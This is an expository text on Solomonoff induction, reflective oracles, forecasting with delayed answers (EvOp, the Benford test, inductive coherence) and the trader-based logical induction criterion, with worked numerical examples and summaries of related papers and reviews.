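Lattimore and colleagues proved that the universal semimeasure can indeed fail to learn the rule. They first construct strings after which M expects the sequence to end:

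1. Choose a number n and start with the empty string.
2. Run the approximation of M from below until one of the two possible continuations has a weight above 2^(−n).
3. Append the other bit, and go back to step 2.

Each pass discards more than 2^(−n) of the weight, so there are fewer than 2^n passes. After the last one, the procedure waits forever at some string z, whose two continuations together weigh at most 2 × 2^(−n). But z has a much larger weight, because a short program can run the same procedure, print z and then print nothing more. This program needs little more than the number n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits to specify. For n = 20, z weighs at least about 1/400, up to a constant factor, while its continuations together weigh at most 1/524,000.

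Joining such strings for larger and larger n, and then writing every bit twice, gives a sequence that obeys the repetition rule. At infinitely many even positions, M gives the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, suspect that this happens for some universal semimeasures but not all.

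M assigns the missing probability to the sequence ending, and hardly any to the wrong bit. Solomonoff's normalisation removes this problem by dividing the forecasts for 0 and 1 by their sum. If M gives 0.3 to a 0, 0.1 to a 1 and 0.6 to no further bit, the normalised forecasts are 0.75 and 0.25. Normalising never lowers the probability of a string, so dominance and the K ln 2 bound still hold. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised mixture learns the repetition rule, and more generally any computable rule that is always right when it makes a prediction. The mixture's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 on the bits that the rule predicts.

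That proof relied on an unpublished result, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of it. In November 2026 they gave a new proof for a slightly narrower class of rules, with the first bounds on how fast the learning happens. Even for the repetition rule, the probabilities given to the wrong bit can tend to zero and still add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. The sum of their squares is always finite, but the proven bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule. For a 100-bit rule the bound is more than 2^200, compared with 69.3 for a 100-bit hypothesis that predicts every bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a much smaller bound holds in general, but they prove one for classification tasks in which a program with a known time limit computes the labels.

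They illustrate the infinite sum with the old induction question of how likely the sun is to rise every day forever if it has always risen so far. After a long run of zeros, the mixture becomes nearly certain that only zeros will follow. But if only the even bits are all zeros, some sequences of odd bits make the mixture's chances of a 1 at each later even position add up to infinity. Multiplying its forecasts of a 0 at those positions then gives probability 0 that the pattern lasts forever, even though the chance of a 1 at the next even position tends to zero. This is less worrying than it sounds, because any computable random process has probability 0 of producing such a sequence of odd bits.

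### Reflective oracles

The infinite sum would be impossible if the pool contained one more hypothesis, which follows the rule wherever the rule makes a prediction. On the other bits it copies the mixture's own forecast, so it behaves there like a sleeping forecaster. The hypothesis and the mixture would lose exactly the same amount on those bits, so the whole K ln 2 bound would apply to the bits the rule predicts.

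Solomonoff's pool does not contain this copying hypothesis for the repetition rule, because the pool's members must be approximable from below and the mixture's forecasts are not. Leike and Hutter proved this about the forecasts by contradiction. If they were approximable from below, the pool would contain the copying hypothesis, and dominance would contradict the failure that Lattimore and colleagues had found.

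*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) enlarges the pool to include such hypotheses. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "after the history x, is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than p?" It returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if the two are equal. T may itself consult the oracle.

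The oracle must sometimes answer at random because of programs like Putnam's. One such program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, so that the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. If a program might never output anything, the oracle's answers also determine how to divide the missing probability between 0 and 1. Every hypothesis then becomes an ordinary probability distribution without separate normalisation.

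The pool now consists of all programs that can use the oracle. It contains a predictor that dominates every member, and the other programs in the pool can consult that predictor's forecasts. For a rule that is always right where it makes a prediction, the copying hypothesis therefore gives

total log loss on the covered bits ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is the length of the rule's description and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. The uncovered bits can be anything at all.

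Kusum also covers rules that give only a range for the next bit's probability, such as "between 0.6 and 0.8". The comparison hypothesis then copies the predictor's forecast if it lies inside the range, and otherwise uses the nearest end of the range. If the true probabilities always lie within the ranges, the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the ranges is at most (K + C)(ln 2)/2. With K + C = 100, for example, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether normalised Solomonoff induction can learn rules that give probabilities. This result answers the question for the reflective version but leaves it open for the original.

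The new predictor is not computable either, because no program can replace the oracle, although programs can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also use reflective oracles, but for a predictor that starts from a Solomonoff-style prior over whole universes that include the predictor itself, so it forecasts its own actions along with everything else.

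### From bits to mathematical statements

To apply a sequence predictor to mathematics, one can number all statements and let bit N be 1 if statement N is true. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) described two problems with this idea. First, the universal semimeasure does not account for the bits standing for statements, so it does not give probability 1 to the logical consequences of the bits it has been given. Second, its hypotheses print their bits in order, but proofs can settle statements in any order, so statement 5,000 may have a one-line proof while statement 12 stays open for centuries.

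Demski proposed a different prior, defined by drawing statements at random one after another and rejecting any that contradict the earlier ones. The probability of a statement is the chance that it is eventually accepted. These probabilities are coherent from the start, so they require logical omniscience. A program can only approximate them, by searching longer and longer for contradictions. In another version, programs list the statements, but *a problem with the modified demski prior* sketches an argument, with an admitted gap, that this version loses Solomonoff induction's good performance on ordinary data.

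The LessWrong writer cousin_it (2018) doubted that the problems with the simpler idea were real. *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* proposed searching through the proofs of Peano arithmetic in order of length and updating the universal prior on bit N whenever a proof settled statement N. The writer hoped the prior would pick up every computable regularity among the statements, including rules of logic such as "if A and 'A implies B' are provable, so is B". The prior can only be approximated, not computed, but cousin_it noted that logical induction also converges uncomputably slowly.

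Wei Dai replied that the method would probably settle on useless hypotheses. A short program could search all proofs up to a length of 10^100, print the correct bit for each statement it proved or disproved, and toss a coin for the rest. It would fit all the evidence perfectly, and few programs of similar length could do as well. cousin_it accepted that slow programs would probably dominate, but thought a prior that also rewards speed could deal with this later. Charlie Steiner pointed out that rewarding speed alone would favour a program that merely stores the known answers in a table, so the prior would have to balance speed against length.

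Garrabrant objected to how the mixture combines its hypotheses. Suppose every even bit is 1, the odd bits are uncomputable, and someone adds a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly. Its weight doubles at every odd bit relative to a hypothesis that gives each odd bit a 50% chance of being 1. It can then give a 90% probability to a 0 at some even position. This mistake divides its relative weight by ten, but the next four odd bits multiply it by 16. The hypothesis can therefore distort the mixture's prediction of every fourth even bit forever.

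cousin_it answered that this was a complaint against Bayesian reasoning in general, and that any good method ought to be at least approximately Bayesian. Garrabrant agreed that it was a complaint against Bayes, but only for cases where the prior gives the real world probability 0. He thought that mathematics was such a case, because no hypothesis in the pool can predict all of it correctly. A method for mathematics would then have to let a hypothesis prove itself on one pattern without getting everything else right. He also said that if Solomonoff induction did learn such patterns, it would be because of which hypotheses were in the pool. Kusum's later proof works in just this way, by ensuring that the pool contains the copying hypothesis.

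A reply from Vanessa Kosoy, who asked which theorems the proposal relied on, led cousin_it to retract it. The 2011 result shows that if one bit always equals an earlier one, the normalised mixture learns to predict the later bit after seeing all the bits before it. Kosoy knew of no proof that the mixture would give the two bits the same probability while both were still unknown. Mathematicians often prove that two open conjectures are equivalent long before they settle either. A good reasoner should then immediately give both conjectures nearly the same probability, but a sequence predictor has a guarantee only for the second one, after the first has been settled.

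## Scoring forecasters when answers come late

A Bayesian mixture and Solomonoff's predictor both adjust their weights after every outcome, before the next forecast is due. In mathematics, the next forecast is often due before the outcome is known. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies a program that has to predict the results of computations too large to run, after observing the results of smaller ones. For example, it might observe where a ball ends up in many small simulated environments and then have to predict where it ends up in a large one.

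One could train such a program in stages. It would first learn from small computations to predict medium-sized ones, which are still short enough to check, and then learn from medium-sized ones to predict large ones. The wait for answers grows at every stage. Suppose question n comes up on day n and its calculation finishes on day 2^n. On day 20 the program has only the first four answers. The answer to question 20 arrives on day 1,048,576, after the program has made more than a million further forecasts.

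A good method should find the manageable questions of this kind, such as whether the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7, even when they are mixed in with hopeless ones, such as which programs eventually halt. The "correct" probability of a fixed digit is hard to define, so Garrabrant and colleagues mostly worked with random outcomes, which have well-defined correct probabilities.

### How much delay a mixture can stand

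Late answers do not always ruin the guarantees. If every answer comes exactly d rounds late, one can run d + 1 copies of an ordinary method in rotation, so that each copy has its last answer before its next turn. For convex losses and arbitrary delays, Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, give the best possible regret as being of the order of

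√D + √T,

where T is the number of rounds and D is the sum of all the waits, measured in rounds. With a constant delay d, D is about dT, and regret per round still goes to zero.

Delays may even grow, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of rounds. An anonymous expert made this point in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the foundation commissioned before deciding whether to fund the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). But if delays grow in proportion to the number of rounds, D grows like T² and the bound grows like T. When no loss can exceed 1 in a round, the total loss can't exceed T anyway, so such a bound gives no useful guarantee.

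### The gambler

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor used fair coins to build an environment with delays of this size. Before they see the kth coin, the forecasters have to make 10^(k−1) forecasts of its probability of heads, so they make one for the first coin, ten for the second and a hundred for the third. They know nothing about the current coin's outcome, so the best forecast is always 0.5, which loses 0.25 each time under squared loss.

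A "gambler" always gives heads a probability of 1, so its loss is 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Suppose the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads.

| Coin | Forecasts needed | Result | Total loss of the 0.5 forecaster | Total loss of the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 277.75 | 111 |

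One lucky flip puts the gambler ahead, because nine tenths of all forecasts so far were about that coin. If the fifth coin lands tails, the gambler falls far behind again.

Under log loss, this gambler's loss would become infinite at the first tails. A gambler who gives heads a probability of 0.9 would have a total log loss of about 361 after the same four coins, compared with 770 for the 0.5 forecaster.

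A reviewer asked why the paper did not use exponential weights. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that the coins were designed to show how that method fails. In a pool with the 0.5 forecaster, the heads gambler and an opposite gambler who always says tails, with η = 1/2, the heads gambler has about e^83 times the weight of the 0.5 forecaster after the fourth coin. The method therefore predicts heads with near certainty 10,000 times in a row, for a coin that is just as likely to land tails. Its expected loss is 0.5 per forecast, twice the loss from always predicting 0.5.

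No other method can succeed by this measure either. After each coin, one of the two gamblers has just predicted it correctly and can have lost only on earlier coins, which account for less than a tenth of all forecasts. Any method has an expected loss of at least 0.25 per forecast, because it has no information about how a coin will land when predicting it. After every coin, its expected regret against the better gambler is therefore more than 15% of the number of forecasts, so its average regret cannot go to zero.

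One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers objected that the 0.5 forecaster has no regret in expectation. That is true if one picks the gambler before the coins land, since each gambler's expected loss is then 0.5 per forecast. The 15% comes from comparing the forecaster with whichever gambler the coins favoured. But measuring regret in expectation doesn't help a mixture, because it has to set its weights from actual losses. Another reviewer called the impossibility trivial, though new to the literature.

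A natural fix is to give later forecasts less weight. If the loss on the nth forecast has weight 1/(10n), all but the earliest coins count about equally, because the sum of 1/n over each coin's forecasts is close to ln 10. The gambler's luck then averages out. But if the forecasters have to predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times, the sum is about ten times as large for each coin as for the one before, and the ranking again depends on the latest coin. One could choose a learning rate to suit each environment, but Garrabrant and colleagues consider this much the same as building in the right forecaster from the beginning.

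The example is artificial, but real computations could behave similarly. The paper suggests a chaotic component that appears many times in larger and larger simulations. In mathematics, a thousand open statements might all depend on one conjecture.

Garrabrant had also tried a weaker standard, in *Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty*. A method knows only the first ln n outcomes when it predicts the nth, or 14 outcomes when it predicts the millionth. It fails only if its total log loss minus an adviser's tends to infinity, so the difference can swing widely without counting as failure. Garrabrant conjectured that every method would fail in some environment against one of two advisers, one who always says 1/3 and one who always says 2/3. Janos Kramer disproved this, as Garrabrant reported in *another concise open problem*. The discussion of the first post also contains an argument that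 every method does fail if the advisers instead say 1/2 − 1/(n+3) and 1/2 + 1/(n+3). If that argument is right, no method can meet even the weaker standard once the advisers' forecasts can vary.

### EvOp

The gamblers do well because they can make many forecasts that all depend on one unseen answer. (Logical induction later handles this by limiting what a trader can lose.) Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor proposed an algorithm called EvOp, short for "eventually optimal", which counts only one forecast from each such batch. To compare forecaster A with forecaster B, it works as follows:

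1. Find a question on which both give forecasts that differ by more than some margin 1/m.
2. Ignore all further questions until the answer to this one arrives.
3. Add A's loss minus B's loss to A's score, subtract a small allowance, and go back to step 1.

A low score is good for A. In the coin environment, this leaves one test per coin. After the four coins in the table, the gambler has lost 3 on its tests and the 0.5 forecaster has lost 1. Ignoring the allowance, the gambler's score falls by 0.25 with each heads and rises by 0.75 with each tails, so on average it rises by 0.25 per coin, however many forecasts each coin required.

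Under squared loss, a forecast that differs from the true probability by δ has an expected loss δ² higher than the correct forecast. A test takes place only if δ is more than 1/m, so a wrong forecaster loses more than the correct one by over 1/m² per test on average. The allowance is ε/m², with ε fixed below 1, which is too small to keep a wrong forecaster from being rejected but prevents the correct one from being rejected after a run of bad luck.

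EvOp makes this comparison for every pair of forecasters on a list and every margin. It judges each forecaster by its worst comparison and copies the one whose worst comparison is best. The list may be infinite, in which case some forecasters will always have had a lucky streak, so a rival in position j needs a lead of about j + m before the comparison counts. EvOp also penalizes forecasters more the further down the list they are, so it has to search only finitely many at any time.

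Forecasters may abstain, as in the earlier work on sleeping forecasters. The theorem applies when the list contains a forecaster whose every forecast has the lowest expected loss given everything observed so far, and when all the questions it answers are eventually settled. On those questions, the difference between EvOp's loss and that forecaster's loss then tends to zero with probability 1. This is stronger than a bound on average regret because it concerns each forecast separately. It also lets EvOp learn one predictable pattern even if it can't predict the rest of the questions. A reviewer found gaps in the original proof. Soares agreed that it was "a bit lax", and Taylor supplied clarifications.

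The theorem requires some forecaster on the list to be optimal, which is a demanding condition. If the best forecaster is only nearly optimal, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the paper leaves that case to future work. One reviewer did not expect the condition to hold "in any remotely practical setting".

EvOp also learns extremely slowly, because its progress depends on the number of tests. In the coin environment, 20 tests take more than 10^19 forecasts. There is a proven general bound for a finite list of forecasters that always answer and keep disagreeing. Let g(t) be a time by which the answer to question t has arrived, and h(t) a time by which the optimal forecaster and any given rival have disagreed again after time t. To reduce the probability of still following a wrong forecaster to p, EvOp needs a number of tests roughly proportional to log(1/p). Applying g and then h once for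 each test gives a bound on the time this takes.

If the answer to question n arrives on day 2^n and the forecasters always disagree, the first four test results arrive on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The fifth arrives on a day whose number has almost 20,000 digits. The paper says that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement". If some computations never finish, g is infinite and there is no bound.

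Another gap between the theorem and mathematics is that mathematical answers are fixed. The proof uses only properties that random sequences have with probability 1, so it also applies to fixed sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. But no program can find a pattern in such a sequence, so a forecaster can learn only the overall odds. To apply to mathematics, the theorem would need a definition of sequences that look random to every *fast* program, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not know of a satisfactory one.

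### The Benford test

Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) had already used a definition of this kind for a narrower purpose in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. They studied the first digits of a sequence of powers of 3 that quickly becomes enormous. The sequence starts with 3³ = 27 and 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

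Under Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Mathematicians have proved this for the powers of 3, so about 30.1% (log₁₀ 2) of them start with a 1. The paper argues that 30.1% is therefore the only reasonable quick estimate of the probability that a number far along the sequence of enormous numbers starts with a 1. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its probabilities for these statements converge to log₁₀ 2 while it stays within a set limit on computing time.

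It would be easy to pass by writing log₁₀ 2 into the program. The generalized test therefore covers every sequence of statements whose truth values look like independent flips of a biased coin. The paper calls such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. A fast program must be able to recognize its members, and the axioms must settle each of them. In addition, no fast program may be able to pick out members that are true much more or less often than p. Among the first m statements that a program of k bits selects, the share of true ones must differ from p by less than

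c k √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. Independent coin flips satisfy this with probability 1. The paper assumes, without proof, that the statements about first digits form an irreducible pattern.

The algorithm that passes the generalized test has to determine which statements are similar, the same difficulty that arose with the matrix exponent, and it does so by trying all short programs. To judge a candidate probability P for statement N, it checks P against each short program Y that accepts N. For example, Y might accept only every second statement in the sequence. For each Y, the algorithm looks for a simple class X that also contains N. Among the earlier statements in X that Y accepts and that the algorithm has had time to settle, the share of true ones should be close to P. The algorithm then outputs the P whose worst result across all Y is best.

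The algorithm's probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern. If it allows time T(N) for each program it runs, its total running time is O(T(N) N⁴ log T(N)). For every theorem, the probabilities it gives to versions with more and more double negations in front converge to 1. It is unclear whether the corresponding probabilities converge for a statement that the axioms do not settle. The paper also left open whether any algorithm could both pass the generalized test and have coherent probabilities in the limit.

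### Inductive coherence

EvOp has a similar weakness. It learns about each question separately, so its probabilities for a statement and its negation may not add up to 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from coherence instead. It gives exact conditions for probabilities to be roughly coherent while statements are still undecided, which is one of the desiderata listed earlier.

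Write P_n(A) for the probability of statement A on day n. A method is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If A₁ provably implies A₂, A₂ provably implies A₃, and so on, then P_n(A_n) converges.
- If for every n it is provable that exactly one of A_n, B_n and C_n is true, then P_n(A_n) + P_n(B_n) + P_n(C_n) tends to 1.

The last two conditions apply to every sequence of statements that a program can write down in polynomial time, even if the proofs of the relations between those statements are far longer than anything the method could check by day n.

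These conditions imply that if A_n and B_n are provably equivalent for every n, their probabilities approach each other. Exactly one of A_n and "not A_n" is true, and so is exactly one of B_n and "not A_n". If we take a contradiction as the third statement, both P_n(A_n) + P_n(not A_n) and P_n(B_n) + P_n(not A_n) tend to 1, so the difference between P_n(A_n) and P_n(B_n) tends to 0. The proposal to use Solomonoff's prior could not guarantee this link between equivalent open statements. The conditions also imply that P_n(A_n) tends to 1 if the A_n are theorems that a program can quickly list, and that the probabilities are coherent in the limit of unlimited time.

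The paper gives such a method, based on a variant of Demski's prior. On day n, the method considers 2^n random programs and runs each for 2^n steps. It accepts the statements a program prints unless a search through proofs of up to 2^n characters finds a conflict with what it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that the method accepts it. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy noted that this takes time doubly exponential in n. Soares replied that this was progress, because the older ideal methods of induction were not computable. The reviewer also suspected that no program could compute how far a given day's probability still was from its limit.

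Inductive coherence also does little to make probabilities match frequencies. It makes the probabilities of the ten possible values for a distant digit of pi add up to about 1, but a method could meet that condition by giving 91% to 7 and 1% to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no reason to expect an inductively coherent method to give each value the sensible 10%.

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (April 2016) presented EvOp and inductive coherence as solutions to separate problems, and described the Benford test as a limited early version of the work on delays. The methods for learning frequencies did not seem to help with logical relations, or vice versa, and the two solutions looked hard to reconcile. Soares did not find either paper "particularly compelling on its own", but wrote that September that attempts to combine their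 advantages had led to logical induction.

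## Replacing forecasters with traders

EvOp scores forecasters one question at a time, so it cannot reward a forecaster for noticing that two answers contradict each other. Logical induction replaces the forecasters with traders, which buy and sell tickets on statements at prices that the method announces every day. If a statement and its double negation have different prices, a trader with no opinion on whether the statement is true can still make a guaranteed profit by buying the cheaper ticket and selling the more expensive one. Traders also see the combined prices, so each can correct one small error and leave everything else alone. Garrabrant and colleagues call this a key difference from earlier ways of combining experts.

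### Prices, shares and plausible worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. The price of statement A on day n, written P_n(A), is a rational number between 0 and 1. A share in A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. If P_n(A) = 0.40, a trader can buy or sell any number of shares in A for 40 cents each on day n, and the market always takes the other side of the trade. A trader may also sell shares it does not own, in which case it owes $1 per share if A is true.

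The definition also has to specify a share's value while nobody knows whether A is true. Under the simplest rule, a share would pay $1 when the deductive process lists A. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that the price would then be a forecast of whether A is provable. If the axioms prove neither A nor "not A", neither share would ever pay, and the two prices would not have to add up to 1.

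Garrabrant and colleagues instead value shares in plausible worlds. A world W marks every statement as true, W(A) = 1, or false, W(A) = 0. It is plausible on day n if it meets two conditions:

- It marks as true every statement in D_n, the deductive process's list on day n.
- It respects the logical connectives, so that W(not A) = 1 − W(A), W(A and B) = 1 exactly when W(A) and W(B) are both 1, and so on.

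The set of these worlds is written PC(D_n), for "propositionally consistent".

A plausible world can contradict arithmetic. On day 1, for example, there may be one in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8, because ruling this out takes some arithmetic, not just the meaning of "and" and "not". The world stops being plausible once the list contains a statement that excludes it. This standard is weak enough for a program to apply. For any finite set of statements, the program can use a truth table to find which combinations of true and false are still plausible.

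### Trading strategies and traders

A trading strategy for day n consists of a formula for each statement it trades. The formula turns the prices up to and including day n into a number of shares to buy, or to sell if the number is negative. In symbols, a strategy that trades the statements A₁ to A_k is

T_n = x₁·(A₁ − P_n(A₁)) + … + x_k·(A_k − P_n(A_k)),

where x₁ to x_k are the numbers of shares. Each bracket stands for one share minus the price paid for it. To find what the trade is worth in a world W, one replaces each A_i by W(A_i). The formulas for the x's may contain prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by a number that is at least 1.

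Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with three statements. "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, its negation costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader bets that 1+1=2 and that the conjecture is overpriced by buying four shares in the first statement, selling three in the second and selling one in the third, for a net cost of 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has listed "1+1=2", the trade gains 53 cents in plausible worlds where the conjecture is true and $1.53 in those where it is false. Before then, there may also be a plausible world where 1+1 is not 2 and the conjecture is true, in which the trade loses $6.47.

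A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, …, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out T_n in time polynomial in n. The program writes only the formulas, and the day's prices go into them afterwards.

### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader's net worth on day n in a world W is W(T₁ + … + T_n), which is its cash plus the value its shares have in that world. The trader exploits the market if the set

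{ W(T₁ + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1 and W in PC(D_n) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader's debt then never exceeds some fixed sum in any plausible world, while its possible gains pass every sum.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Equivalently, for every such trader, the set above either has an upper bound or has no lower bound.

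Suppose that A costs $0.40 and "not A" costs $0.45. A trader buys one share of each for $0.85. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1.00 immediately, even if nobody ever proves or disproves A. The trader is sure of a $0.15 profit without knowing what A means. If the prices stay the same and it buys one pair a day, its net worth on day n is $0.15n in every plausible world. This is never negative and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the market corrects the prices after 1,000 days, the trader keeps its $150 but has not exploited the market, because the criterion allows any finite profit.

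The same kind of trade, called arbitrage, works for other logical relations. A trader might buy ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader gains at least $5 even if the axioms prove neither A nor B.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) used trades like these to test language models, measuring the largest guaranteed profit per share traded. For the pair above, this is 0.075. By a known theorem, this profit equals the smallest adjustment that makes the prices coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change in any one price. Here, moving the prices to 0.475 and 0.525 changes each by 0.075. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trades on negations and on differently formatted versions of the same question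 made guaranteed profits of up to 0.15.

Dragonevskiy then trained a model against such a trader. This cut the profit from negation trades by a factor of about 100, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative probabilities, and preventing this required an extra term for calibration. The probabilities can become uninformative because a trader that only compares statements with their negations cannot exploit a market that prices every statement at 0.50. Exploiting that market requires some information about which statements are true.

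### Theorems with late proofs

Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃, …, and the market prices A_n at $0.50 on day n. A_n is not proved until day 2^n, and nothing proved before then bears on it. A trader who buys one share in A_n on each day n pays $0.50 for a share that will eventually be worth $1.

By day n the trader has spent n/2 dollars, but only about log₂ n of the proofs have arrived. In the worst plausible world all the other statements are false, so its net worth there is

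log₂ n (rounded down) − n/2.

The trader's worst-case debt is $6 on day 20, $491 on day 1,000 and $499,981 on day 1,000,000. It grows without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market. The same rule disqualifies the gambler from the coin example, who has to stake about ten times as much on each coin as on the one before.

The trader can fix this by waiting for each proof before buying again. It buys A₁ on day 1 and, when the proof arrives on day 2, buys A₂. That proof arrives on day 4, and the trader goes on to buy A₄, A₁₆ and A₆₅,₅₃₆ in the same way. It never has more than 50 cents at risk, and after k proofs its net worth is at least (k − 1)/2 dollars in every plausible world. The definition of exploitation sets no deadline, so this trader does exploit the market, though extremely slowly, on the same timetable as EvOp's tests.

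Making smaller and smaller bets instead of waiting limits a trader's gains as well as its losses. If the trader buys one share, then half a share, then a quarter, and so on, it can never lose or gain more than $1. However, a trader that buys the same theorem every day does not have to wait between purchases. If "1+1=2" costs 50 cents every day and its proof arrives on day 30, the trader's worst-case debt reaches $14.50 on day 29. On day 30, it has paid $15 for shares that are now worth $30, and it gains another 50 cents every day after that.

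A trader that waits has to check whether a bet is settled, which might take longer than polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues let the trader run the check for each earlier day's list, but for at most n steps on day n. If no check has finished with a definite answer, the trader treats the bet as still open. It may therefore wait longer than necessary, but it never takes on too much risk.

The risk rule also matters for traders that never hold a share until it is settled. Suppose a price moves back and forth between 0.40 and 0.60. A trader might buy 10 shares at the low price and sell them at the high one, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It profits from every batch, but its net worth could be as low as −$4, −$38 and −$378 just before the three sales. A trader that never holds more than one share makes 20 cents on every cycle and exploits the market.

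### Why trades must be continuous

Strategies respond to the prices of the same day, so if a market sets prices by looking at the strategies, the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. Some statements make this circularity worse by referring to the market's own prices, which a statement of arithmetic can do because a program computes the market. An example is χ, the statement "the price of χ today is below 0.5".

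The sentence χ is true exactly when its price is below 0.5. A trader could buy one share of χ if the price is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. If the price is 0.49, χ is true, and the trader makes 51 cents on the share it buys. If the price is 0.50, χ is false, and the trader keeps the 50 cents from its sale. This trader trades at every price and always makes at least 50 cents. With a new copy of χ each day, it could exploit any market.

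Garrabrant and colleagues rule it out by requiring the number of shares to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a very small change in price can cause only a very small change in the trade. All the operations allowed in the formulas are continuous. For example, a trader may buy

max(−1, min(1, 100·(0.5 − p)))

shares in χ when its price is p. It buys a full share at 0.49 or below, a tenth of a share at 0.499 and nothing at 0.50, and it sells a full share at 0.51 or above. In general, if a continuous strategy buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither, and the method for computing prices relies on this.

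The requirement amounts to letting traders see prices only with limited precision, which reduces their profits only a little. A rule such as "buy one share if the price is below 0.60" can become "buy nothing at 0.60 or above, one share at 0.59 or below, and a proportional amount in between". The trader misses part of the profit only when the price is within a cent of the limit.

A trader can also make its formulas steeper over time, so the price of χ can't stay far from 0.5. Write χ_n for the copy that refers to the price on day n. If the price of χ_n on day n were below 0.49 on infinitely many days, χ_n would be true on those days. A trader could then buy at under 49 cents, wait for the proof, and repeat. If the price were above 0.51 infinitely often, the trader could sell instead. The same argument works for any margin, so in a logical inductor the price of χ_n on day n tends to 0.5.

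If the statement is "my price today is below 0.8", its price tends to 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the price as so close to 0.8 that efficient traders cannot determine which side it is on, and the statement as looking 80% likely to be true. A reflective oracle resolves a similar paradox by answering at random. Logical induction uses no randomness, and the uncertainty comes only from the traders' limited computing time.

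### Which traders to include

Polynomial time is a convenient limit because a polynomial-time program can run another one a polynomial number of times and stay within the limit, so a trader has room for bookkeeping. With a larger class of traders, the market has to get more patterns right. For example, the nth digit of pi can be calculated in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time trader could exploit a market that priced "the nth digit is a 7" at 10 cents on every day n. The known methods for the 10^n-th digit take exponential time. A market could keep pricing "the 10^n-th digit is a 7" at 10 cents against polynomial-time traders, but not if exponential-time traders were included.

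It is not necessary to design a new market for these faster-growing time limits. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* proves that if P₁, P₂, P₃, … is a logical inductor for polynomial-time traders, then its prices on days 2^(2^n), taken by themselves, form a logical inductor for exponential-time traders. These are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion, and so on. The deductive process has to skip the same days. The proof is by contradiction:

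1. Suppose that an exponential-time trader exploits the sparse sequence of prices. It needs at most c·2^(n^c) steps to produce its nth strategy, for some constant c.
2. Define a second trader for the original market, which makes the first trader's nth trade on day 2^(2^n) and does nothing on all other days.
3. On day 2^(2^n), a polynomial-time trader may use a number of steps polynomial in 2^(2^n). This is eventually far more than c·2^(n^c), because 2^n grows faster than n^c.
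4. The second trader therefore runs in polynomial time and exploits the original market, which is impossible.

The converse is false, because a market could have excellent prices on the selected days and arbitrary prices on the rest, so that its prices never converge.

A larger class of traders also makes the prices take longer to compute. Suppose a trader had enough time on day n to calculate the market's price for χ_n. It could then determine whether χ_n was true, and its strategy could be the number 1 for "buy" or −1 for "sell". The continuity requirement would allow this, because constants are continuous functions. If the trader waited for each bet to be settled before placing the next, it would exploit the market. So no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time, and a market safe from all exponential-time traders needs more than exponential time. If the class included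 every computable trader, no computable market could be safe.

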